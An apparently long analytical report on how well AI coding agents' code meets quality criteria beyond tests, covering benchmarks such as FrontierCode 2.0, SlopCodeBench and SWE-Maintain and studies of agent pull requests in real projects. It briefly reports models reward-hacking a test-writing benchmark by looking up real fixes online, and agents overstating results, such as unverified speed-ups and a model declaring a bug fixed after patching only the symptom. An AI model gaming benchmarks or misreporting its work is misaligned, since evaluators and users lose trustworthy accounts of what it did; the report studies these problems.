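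The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met. GPT-3 soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 could define the image-recognition network but made mistakes in the training or the game. GPT-4 Turbo often left the functions for the hard parts empty. o1 built a proper search and debate game in one of its three attempts. The programs from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors. For instance, a missing minus sign on the dishonest player's turns made the two players cooperate.

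Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment, but most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. The ability seems to appear suddenly in August 2025 when attempts are scored pass/fail, but the number of requirements the models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years earlier.

Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability q, it meets all of them with probability q¹⁴.

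| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 98% | 75% |

Raising the success rate on each requirement from 50% to 80% increases the pass rate only from about zero to 4%, while the much smaller improvement from 90% to 98% increases it from 23% to 75%.

In 2023, a check on the whole task would have rejected every attempt, and a model can't learn from a reward that never varies. The task could have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning only because the models weren't good enough yet. Once they could write partly correct programs, scoring them on the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones.

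One task can show that hidden progress is possible, but not how common it is. The researcher chose this task as an illustration, and the number of requirements met depends on how one person divided up the work. The 2018 paper, or code based on it, may also have been in later models' training data. The requirements mostly test whether the program is correct, so the result is weak evidence about readability or design. Successive models might meet more of a maintainer's criteria every year and still keep failing the last one if it differs in kind from the others.

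Tests hide partial progress too, since SWE-bench gives no credit for a partial fix. Judged quality probably hides more of it at present, because merge rates are lower than pass rates and a patch usually has to meet more conditions to be merged than to pass tests. Someone who looks only at merge rates could therefore underestimate how fast models are improving. FrontierCode would show trends better if Cognition also published the share of criteria each model meets, including for patches that fail a blocker.

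### Harder criteria in version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a new version of the benchmark, with tasks from 55% more projects than version 1.1 and 43% more blocking criteria. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls *thoroughness*, which means meeting unstated requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For example, if a user reports a bug and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, a thorough agent fixes both.

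Most benchmarks leave the model much less to infer. Cognition's example is a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list the features to leave out, specify how to treat unusual inputs and require the result to be at least 5,000 times faster than the original on a particular kind of network. A model can do very well on tasks like this and still do badly when a user's request is two sentences long.

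Every model that Cognition compared scored lower on version 2.0, but some fell much further than others. The last column roughly estimates the effect of the extra blockers alone. If blockers are independent and equally hard, adding 43% more to a task changes a pass rate of P to P^1.43. The estimate uses scores in place of pass rates, which are usually only slightly higher.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Estimate from extra blockers alone |
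|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 41% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 35% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 31% |

The two leading models did slightly better than the estimate, so for them version 2.0 may be harder mainly because it has more ways to fail. The other six did clearly worse than the estimate. They may be worse at handling large changes and unstated requirements, or their developers may have trained them on criteria like those in version 1.1, which would have raised their scores there without making them equally good at the new tasks.

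Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0 and lost more than half its score. This fall is weak evidence of overfitting, in which training improves results on one set of tasks much more than on similar ones. SWE-2 is the most natural place to look for overfitting because Cognition knew the older criteria better than anyone, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost an even larger share of their scores, and nothing suggests that their developers had special knowledge of the benchmark. Cognition deserves some credit for including SWE-2 in the table, since it could have left it out.

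Whatever the cause, the eight models were within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 but are spread over 28 points on version 2.0. Most developers trailed the leaders by much more on version 2.0 than their version 1.1 scores suggested. A trend in judged quality can depend on which criteria a benchmark includes.

### Tests and documentation

METR's 2025 reviewers found most of the agent's patches lacking in tests and documentation. Of the two, tests are far easier to evaluate.

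Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 90 tasks in which an agent must write missing tests for a large project. The instructions describe the behaviour to be tested in general terms, and the agent must work out which tests are needed and where they belong. The tests should cover that behaviour, stay within its scope and be easy to maintain. The best models score under 45%.

Some agents also cheated on this benchmark. In July 2026 Scale Labs changed the dataset after noticing that strong models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, had started looking up the projects' real fixes online or in installed copies of the software. Grading for quality doesn't prevent this kind of reward hacking, because a human-written patch copied from the project will usually satisfy a quality rubric too.

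None of these benchmarks focuses on documentation. It isn't one of the six areas listed in FrontierCode's launch post, though a maintainer could include it under code quality. The closest is Codebase QnA, another part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, in which agents answer 124 hard questions about how large programs work. For one question, the agent has to run a mail server called maddy to find out how many times it tries to connect to a server that never replies, how long it waits each time and what it writes in its log.

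The best models meet every rubric item on about 30% of these questions, which is a strict standard. If each question had ten independent items, a model that got 89% of items right would meet all ten on only 31% of questions. So the 30% could mean most answers are largely correct, with one or two mistakes.

An agent that misunderstands a program can't document it accurately, so these results are relevant to documentation. But they don't measure the other qualities of good documentation. A correct answer to an expert's question may be far too detailed for a new user, and the agent doesn't have to decide what needs explaining. A better test might give people only the AI-written documentation and measure whether they can use the software.

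No published series appears to score AI-written documentation the same way across several generations of models, so it is unknown whether documentation has improved faster or more slowly than test scores.

### Security that nobody checked

A program can work correctly for ordinary users and still be insecure. Suppose an agent writes a function that takes a file name and returns that file from a public folder. The tests call it with "photo.jpg" and get the right picture. An attacker calls it with "../passwords.txt", where the two dots mean "go up one folder", and gets a private file. One more test would catch this mistake, but only if the person who wrote the tests thought of it.

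For this reason, a security benchmark should report two rates for the same code: F, the share of programs that work, and B, the share that both work and resist attack.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Works (F) | 50% | 80% |
| Works and is secure (B) | 30% | 48% |
| Works but is insecure (F − B) | 20% | 32% |
| Secure share of working programs (B/F) | 60% | 60% |

The newer model produces far more programs that work and are secure than the older one, but also far more that work and are insecure. A working program is no more likely to be secure than before. If users run whatever works, they will run more insecure code, but only because they have more code that works. Security would be getting worse relative to function if the share of working programs that are secure (B/F) fell.

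FrontierCode 2.0 has tasks that involve fixing security holes. Cognition reviewed its reference solutions more strictly for this version because an attack often depends on a small detail. During one automatic review, an agent found a vulnerability in merged code that the project's human reviewers had missed. Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it. Human approval isn't a reliable measure of security, and a benchmark that perfectly matched maintainers' decisions would also repeat their oversights.

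The security study that Kadam reviewed also suggests that models can write safer code when an automatic checker points out the faults.

### What can't be checked and what nobody rewarded

Judged quality could lag because software can't check it, or because developers haven't rewarded it in training. In the first case, better training will be slow to arrive because developers would have to find a reliable substitute for human judgment. In the second, a property could improve quickly once developers decide to reward it.

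A program can check several of the weak points in these benchmarks fairly well. A script can count the files that a patch changed, and running an agent's tests on the unfixed code takes seconds. An ordinary test would expose a missed second copy of a bug. Security flaws like the one in the file example are just as easy to test for, and efficiency, which hardly improved with ability among Kadam's 13 models, is even easier. This favours the second explanation for a large part of the lag.

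Recognizing the LOG_WARNING fault first took judgment, because a maintainer had to foresee that someone might one day redirect the warnings. Once the maintainer had written the criterion down, a judge could apply it to thousands of patches, and a developer could use it as a reward. Writing a criterion for each new piece of code remains hard. Cognition spent over 40 hours on each task, whereas SWE-bench took its tests from existing pull requests with almost no work per task. The work of writing criteria may therefore explain part of the lag that looks like a limit on what software can check.

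Thoroughness criteria are hard for a related reason. A developer can easily reward an agent for fixing the second copy of a bug in tasks where someone has already found that copy. In real use nobody has, and the agent must decide how far to look. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives an encouraging example, though it comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. It reports that Opus 5 found the cause of a bug in a popular package manager (a program that installs other software) and fixed a rare case that the project's own patch had missed, while a competing model fixed only the symptom and declared the bug resolved.

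A developer could test the two explanations fairly directly by rewarding scope, useful tests and security, but not design, when training one generation of models. If the rewarded properties then rose as fast as test scores and design didn't, the reward would be the likely cause. If design rose as well, skills probably transfer from one property to another. Some developers already train with such rewards and may have the data to settle this. The published benchmark results can't separate the properties because they give only one overall score for each model.

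## Experiments on how well agent-written code can be extended

Maintainability is how easily someone can later understand, change and extend code. Reviewers usually judge it by reading the code, but researchers can also test part of it without relying on a reviewer's opinion, by having someone build on the code and then running tests on the result. If the same follow-up task fails more often on one version of a program than on another, the first version was harder to extend.

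Five studies from 2026 use some form of this idea. In all of them, agents do the later work, because recruiting enough programmers would be slow and expensive. The results therefore apply most directly to code that agents will maintain, since a person might struggle with a tangled function that gives an agent no trouble.

### Long sequences of changes

SWE-bench starts every task from code that people wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier mistakes. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides parts of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a piece of functionality that makes sense on its own. Agents work through a project's milestones in order and never get a clean copy of the code, so any mistakes they make stay in the code they build on. The score combines how much of the new functionality works with how much of the old functionality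 still works.

Leading models scored over 80% on isolated tasks, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones. The agents added working features at a steady rate but broke existing ones faster than they repaired them, and this caused failures in later milestones that depended on the broken features.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started agents from an old version of a project and had them work towards a newer one. On average, the two versions are 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes) apart. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements. A second agent changes the code to meet them, and the tests run again. A task ends when every test passes or after 20 rounds. The paper covers 100 tasks, but the published set has grown to 226, according to *Runnable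 Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

The main measure, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the agent's progress after each round:

e = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the share of the gap in passing tests between the old and new versions that the agent has closed by round i. It is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. Setting γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, on the reasoning that an agent that writes poor code early on will make less progress later. If an agent has closed 20%, 50% and 80% of the gap after three rounds, its score is 0.5 with γ = 1 and 0.63 with γ = 2.

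Among the 20 models tested, newer ones always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and models released in 2026 made the largest gains. Chen and colleagues also counted the tasks in which an agent never broke a test that had been passing. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, managed this in more than half of their tasks, and most did so in less than a quarter. Journal du Net's *Dette technique*, a press report that covers 18 models, gives the rates as 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 37% for both Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and 23% for GPT-5.2.

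Part of the rise from 51% to 76% between two consecutive models may come from finishing sooner, because stronger models needed fewer rounds. If each round has a 5% chance of breaking something, an agent that takes 20 rounds has a 36% chance of breaking nothing, while an equally careful agent that takes six rounds has a 74% chance. EvoScore has a similar weakness, because a model that is better at passing tests will close more of the gap even if its code is no easier to extend.

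### How tangled the code becomes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured the code itself as well as the test results. An agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program, and then extends it over three to eight stages called checkpoints. One program searches source code. It handles only Python files at first, and later checkpoints add other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have a lot to rewrite. The instructions describe only what the program should do, and the agent never sees the tests.

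The current version of SlopCodeBench has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. An earlier version had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, so its figures may differ. None of the 15 models passed every test for a whole problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. (Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard gives 14.29%, a difference of one checkpoint.) It passed all the tests of newly requested behaviour at 28.1% of checkpoints. So at about half of the checkpoints where it got the new behaviour right, it failed a test of behaviour from an earlier checkpoint.

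Orlanski and colleagues track two *static metrics*, which are numbers that a program calculates from code without running it. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns:

verbosity = flagged or duplicated lines / all lines

*Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It uses *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is usually one more than the number of places where the code branches. The calculation has two steps:

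mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions.

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 100 | 120 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 3 | 25 | 15 |

Only function A is above the cut-off, so erosion is 120/160, or 75%. The cut-off can make the metric jump after a small change. If A had a CC of 10, erosion would be zero, and adding one branch would raise it to about 73%.

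Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, and the model never moved that logic into a shared function.

The agents' code had an average verbosity of 0.44 and an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 for 473 open-source Python projects. Little-known hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones, so the difference doesn't come only from comparing agents with the best human teams. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the human projects, but that comparison is less fair. An agent's step adds a whole set of features, while a step in the human data is the change between two sampled commits and may contain much less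 work.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents wrote more complex code than people. On tasks the models solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code on Pylint, which mostly checks style rules. All 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which combines measures such as cyclomatic complexity into one score. The models changed fewer lines than people did, so extra code doesn't explain the lower scores. Agents may tend to write too much when they start from scratch and to squeeze changes into existing functions when they edit someone else's project.

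### Newer models and better instructions

SlopCodeBench covers several generations of models from two companies, so it provides some evidence about the trend as well as the level. Its core tests check the behaviour that the instructions explicitly request.

| Model | Checkpoints passing core tests | Checkpoints passing all tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.1% | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
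| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's models improved on the tests and wrote much less tangled code. Anthropic's models improved on the core tests, but their code became slightly more tangled. The increase in the Opus models is small enough to be chance. Erosion scores, which measure this tangling, vary by about 0.2 between checkpoints, so with 36 problems the standard error of a difference between two models is at most about 0.05. The GPT models' erosion fell by nearly five times that.

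These results don't support a general claim that code structure lags further behind with each generation. METR's maintainers thought GPT-5's code was much worse than that of Anthropic's models from the same period. OpenAI may therefore have since trained its models to write cleaner code, but the SlopCodeBench results don't confirm this.

Instructions made an even bigger difference. Orlanski and colleagues tried an "anti-slop" prompt, which lists wordy and over-engineered habits for the agent to avoid.

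| Model | Erosion, usual → anti-slop | Verbosity, usual → anti-slop | Checkpoints passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With this prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and almost as concise. The model could evidently write better-structured code, at least by these metrics, but didn't by default. Even with the prompt, the code got worse from the first checkpoint to the last for every model except GPT-5.4. A prompt that made the agents write a plan first reduced erosion and verbosity less. The two prompts raised costs by an average of 12%.

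Cutting erosion by a third to a half didn't help the agents pass more checkpoints, as it should have if tangled structure made these programs hard to extend. They passed the same number or fewer. Perhaps the prompt distracted them from getting the features right, which hid the benefit of less erosion. Or eight checkpoints may be too few for bad structure to start causing failures. Pass rates do fall as erosion rises over the course of a problem, but later checkpoints also have more requirements to satisfy, so the fall isn't good evidence that erosion causes failures.

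### The same task on human and agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether inherited code matters. Its method, CodeThread, gives an agent the same task on two versions of a program.

1. The researchers take a task from a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified and delete the contents of the relevant functions.
2. An agent rewrites the missing code from a description. Its version must pass the tests of existing behaviour but must not already solve the benchmark's issue.
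3. The agent attempts the original issue twice, once on the human code and once on the rewritten code, and the same tests grade both attempts.

The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent worked on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
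| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse extending agent-written code than human-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the individual figures mean little, such as those in the FeatBench row, which uses only 16 tasks and whose largest change comes from two of them. The combined results are more convincing. In 454 cases, only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 64.3% of those it was the attempt on human-written code. If authorship made no difference, the split should have been about even.

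Patel and colleagues compared the two starting versions on length, cyclomatic complexity and two related static metrics, but none predicted which attempt would succeed. A change in how the rewritten code checked its inputs or handled errors was a better predictor. For example, the human code might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version returns an empty value. The existing tests pass either way, but the next feature may depend on the error. When the rewrite included such a change, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% interval: 1.15 to 2.92). Most of the failures remain unexplained, however. An LLM judge traced the failing test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

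### Code that was already failing

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to sequences of three changes. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 such sequences from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

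Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When they also had to pass all the tests from earlier changes, the gap was 14.0 points (19.6% versus 33.6%). Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, because on the first change, when both attempts started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

The researchers then separated the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed any earlier tests when the new task began.

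| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Nearly all of the drop in performance comes from code that was already failing. In the python_unidiff library, an agent had to add a function that reads text from a string. Its version lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. On the next task, the same agent found its faulty logic in the project, reused it and failed again. When it started from the developers' version instead, it solved the second task.

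The 1.9% figure looks worse than it is, because the agent would have had to repair a fault that nobody had told it about and that it had no test to reveal. At the second change, every "inherited failure" comes from a first task that the agent got wrong. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. A project that ran good tests before merging would have rejected many of these patches, so the 14-point loss is closer to the effect of letting an agent work with nobody checking.

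Strict tests also account for some of the failures. In 26% of the failing cases, a name used in the tests was missing from the code, or a function took different inputs from those in the tests. The median task description is 24 words long, so agents may sometimes have written working code under another name, as in OpenAI's pylint example. But naming can't be the whole explanation, because agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

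### Does the structure of the code matter?

The results of CodeThread and SWE-Maintain seem to conflict. In CodeThread, agents usually did worse on rewritten code than on the original code, even though every rewrite passed the existing tests. In SWE-Maintain, when agents' own code passed the earlier tests, they did about as well on it as on the developers' code.

The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Pan and colleagues emphasise the stricter measure, which also counts the earlier tests. On that measure, after they removed a few tasks that the agent's code had already solved or that they couldn't check, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). On the new task alone, which is closer to what CodeThread measures, agents did 1.1 points worse (interval −3.8 to +1.6), so a loss of three points would fit both studies.

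Differences in design could explain the rest. CodeThread discards any rewrite that already solves the next issue, which removes some of the cases where agent code was the better starting point. Its tasks come from well-known benchmarks, so a model may have memorized the original code and its fix, which would help most on the human version. SWE-Maintain also uses newer models.

One of SWE-Maintain's examples shows code that passed its tests but caused trouble later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer had defined file-wide replacements for some outdated names, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Code that the project added later used the developer's names, so it crashed on the agent's version. A reviewer might well have objected to such a narrow fix. However, people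 had written the later code to fit the developer's version, and they would have noticed the missing names immediately if the project had adopted the agent's fix.

The two studies agree on static metrics. Pan and colleagues looked at six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and none predicted when an agent's own code would hurt its next attempt. They could easily have missed a moderate effect, though, because there were only 36 cases in which agent code that passed the earlier tests led to a failure that the developers' code avoided. When agents succeeded on both their own code and the developers' code, they used about 3% more tokens on their own, a difference that could be chance.

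These results are consistent with the finding that agents' code becomes more tangled. SlopCodeBench measures programs that an agent built from scratch, while a typical change in SWE-Maintain affects 17 lines of a project that people organised. Three small changes can't make a well-organised project much more tangled. The decay that Orlanski and colleagues measured may make further changes much harder after 30 changes, or it may never hinder an agent much. A direct test would give agents a tidy and a tangled version of the same program, both passing the same tests, and ask them to add the same series of features to each.

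### How much of the gap is subjective

The gap between test scores and code quality is only partly subjective. Much of the measured difficulty of building on agent-written code comes from incorrect behaviour, such as a feature that never worked or an error that the program now hides. Testing the code through later changes can catch such faults, and developers could use the results as a training reward. The rise in undamaged tasks from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 suggests that progress here can be quick, even if some of the rise comes from needing fewer rounds.

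Structure is harder to judge. A program can calculate an erosion score, but someone still has to decide whether a score of 0.7 is a problem. So far there is little evidence that it is one for agents. These experiments can't show whether it is one for people, because none of them measured how long a programmer takes to understand or change the code. A maintainer who rejects a working patch because it is tangled may therefore be protecting the project from a real problem that the agents' results don't show.

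## What happens to agent-written code in real projects

In real projects, users' requests drive the work and people share it with agents, whereas in the controlled tests of later changes, researchers chose the changes and agents made them. Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Most studies use its records from December 2024 to July 2025. Researchers can trace what each project later did with the code, but nobody randomly assigned tasks to agents and people. Agents may have had easier or harder tasks than people, which alone could make their code look better or worse.

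### Follow-up fixes

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examines how often projects had to fix a change soon after merging it. It starts with 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from popular repositories.

1. For each merged change, a program listed the fixes that the same project merged within the next 30 days and that edited at least one of the same files.
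2. Two of the researchers read 50 of these pairs and decided whether the later change repaired a fault in the earlier one.
3. An LLM judge did the same for the other 4,716 pairs. When a researcher checked a new sample, 54 of the 60 fixes that the judge had confirmed were real.

The main comparison covers only merges from the same period with a full 30 days of follow-up. Of 2,012 agent merges, 74 (3.7%) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.3%), a difference of about 13 per thousand merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The true rates are probably higher for both groups, because the method misses slow fixes, fixes in other files and fixes hidden inside larger changes.

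The extra fixes don't prove that the agents' code was worse. Developers using agents may merge quickly and repair faults in a new pull request, while those writing by hand may repair the same faults before merging. The agents' tasks may also have been harder, and the comparison with human code doesn't adjust for difficulty. Among agent merges in the same repository that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

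The same agent that wrote the faulty change also opened the fix in 69.6% of 263 verified cases. People opened 27.4% of the fixes, and other agents opened the rest. This is some evidence that agents can repair their own mistakes, but "the same agent" means only the same product, and a person may have found the fault, worked out the cause and told the agent what to do.

### Five agents compared

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used AIDev to compare how often projects reverted (undid) five agents' changes within 90 days. The table lists those rates alongside Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' rates of verified fixes.

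| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |

Fix rates and revert rates clearly rank the quality of the agents' code differently. Codex looks worst by fix rate, which is the highest of the group, but best by revert rate, which is the lowest. Devin has the highest revert rate but a lower fix rate than Codex or Cursor. Some of these differences could be due to chance, particularly for Claude Code, whose fix rate is based on only 63 merges.

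The revert rate for human changes was 11.5%, about twice Codex's. This comparison is weaker than it looks because most of the Codex figure reflects different projects. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from repositories that also supplied human ones, while Codex alone has 17,756 in the revert analysis. Kraishan also counted a pull request as reverted if a later commit to the file it changed most had a revert-style message, so undoing someone else's change to that file would probably count too.

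Kraishan also counted later commits per 100 changed lines. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but nearly all of Claude Code's apparent advantage in stability comes from dividing by pull request size. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 2.5 later commits per pull request for Claude Code and 2.8 for people.

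### How long agents' code lasts

Other researchers track how soon someone changes or deletes individual lines of code, and their results conflict. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that Popescu and colleagues found that human lines last longer than every agent's, while Xia and Miller found no clear difference overall but more corrections to agents' code.

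Rahman and colleagues tested whether the choice of method could explain such conflicts by analysing 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, usually lasted longer than human code. In one of the main analyses, a line from these agents that had not yet changed was about 24% less likely to change at any given moment than an unchanged human line.

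The result for Devin, which works more autonomously, depended on whether the researchers treated every line of code as independent. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But one clean-up can alter thousands of lines at once, so those lines aren't separate pieces of evidence. After the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

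Other small choices in the analysis also had large effects. About a third of the human lines were in folders of third-party or machine-generated code, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. When those folders were included, the share of human lines that later changed rose from 30% to 50%. In an earlier version of the work, a program that sorted commits by keyword treated "auth" as a sign of preventive maintenance. It also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits, which created a large false difference in why people changed the code.

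Even a perfect measurement of how long code survives would be weak evidence about the quality of its design. A line may last because it is good, because nobody uses the feature it belongs to, or because developers are afraid to change it. An earlier paper by Rahman and Shihab, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that a file's recent history is a better predictor of when it will next change than who wrote it.

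Rahman and colleagues found that people make most of the later changes to agents' code, and they cite a study in which people did about 83% of the maintenance on files that agents had created. Agents open 70% of the fixes to their own work, but most later changes extend the code rather than repair it.

### Speed-ups that nobody measured

Merged code may lack even the properties that a program could easily check. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the pull requests they had decided on, but only 11% of all 1,262 included a performance test or benchmark.

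The researchers re-ran 30 merged changes. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen also made the program behave differently on inputs that no test covered. The 30 aren't a random sample, since all changed a test. The sample is also small, so the true rate of changes that bring no significant gain or slow the program could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%.

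In one case, Devin rewrote a function in the scheduling program Cal.com and reported that a slow calculation now took 70 milliseconds instead of six seconds. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new speed test, another approved the change, and it was merged 1.1 hours after Devin proposed it.

Maintainers seem to have relied heavily on trust. They accepted 31–37% of performance fixes from agents with little record in the repository and 70% from agents with a good one. They were no more likely to accept fixes that came with tests. Qi and colleagues also re-ran 23 rejected fixes and reproduced the claimed gain in only six, so maintainers may well have filtered out some bad ones. But the rejected fixes were tested more roughly, mostly on workloads that agents had built, so their success rate isn't comparable with that of the accepted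 fixes.

### Why a merge is a weak verdict on quality

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests. In METR's blinded review, maintainers would have accepted only about 21% of the models' patches. Differences in code quality are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since most agent code in real projects dates from the same period as the models METR tested.

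One reason for the difference is that many real merges involve hardly any independent review. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) covers 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and added commits to it. (The paper gives the count as 19,488, which is 77.1% of the sample.) Another 9.8% had one reviewer who added no commits. The developer who approves the code is probably often the one who asked for it, and so already wants it in the project.

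These developers may have edited the code less than Raida and Hou found. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that Codex's commits carry the developer's own login and almost never mention the agent, so Raida and Hou may have counted some of them as human. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a study in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review.

Projects merged 81.2% of single-reviewer pull requests and 80.3% of those that involved several people, Raida told Help Net Security for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). The similar rates don't show that a second reviewer is useless, because the most common type of change was a new feature in the single-reviewer group and a fix in the other, and extra reviewers may have improved the code before it was merged.

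Merge rates also depend on the task and the submitter. Agents' documentation changes were merged 84% of the time, well above the average. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that facts about the submitter were by far the best predictors of a merge, for both people and agents. Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that only 35.7% of the rejections its researchers inspected were clearly due to a failure by the agent, and a third had no visible reason.

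### METR's trials of developer speed

If agents' code needs a lot of checking and tidying, developers may save less time than test scores suggest. METR tested this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

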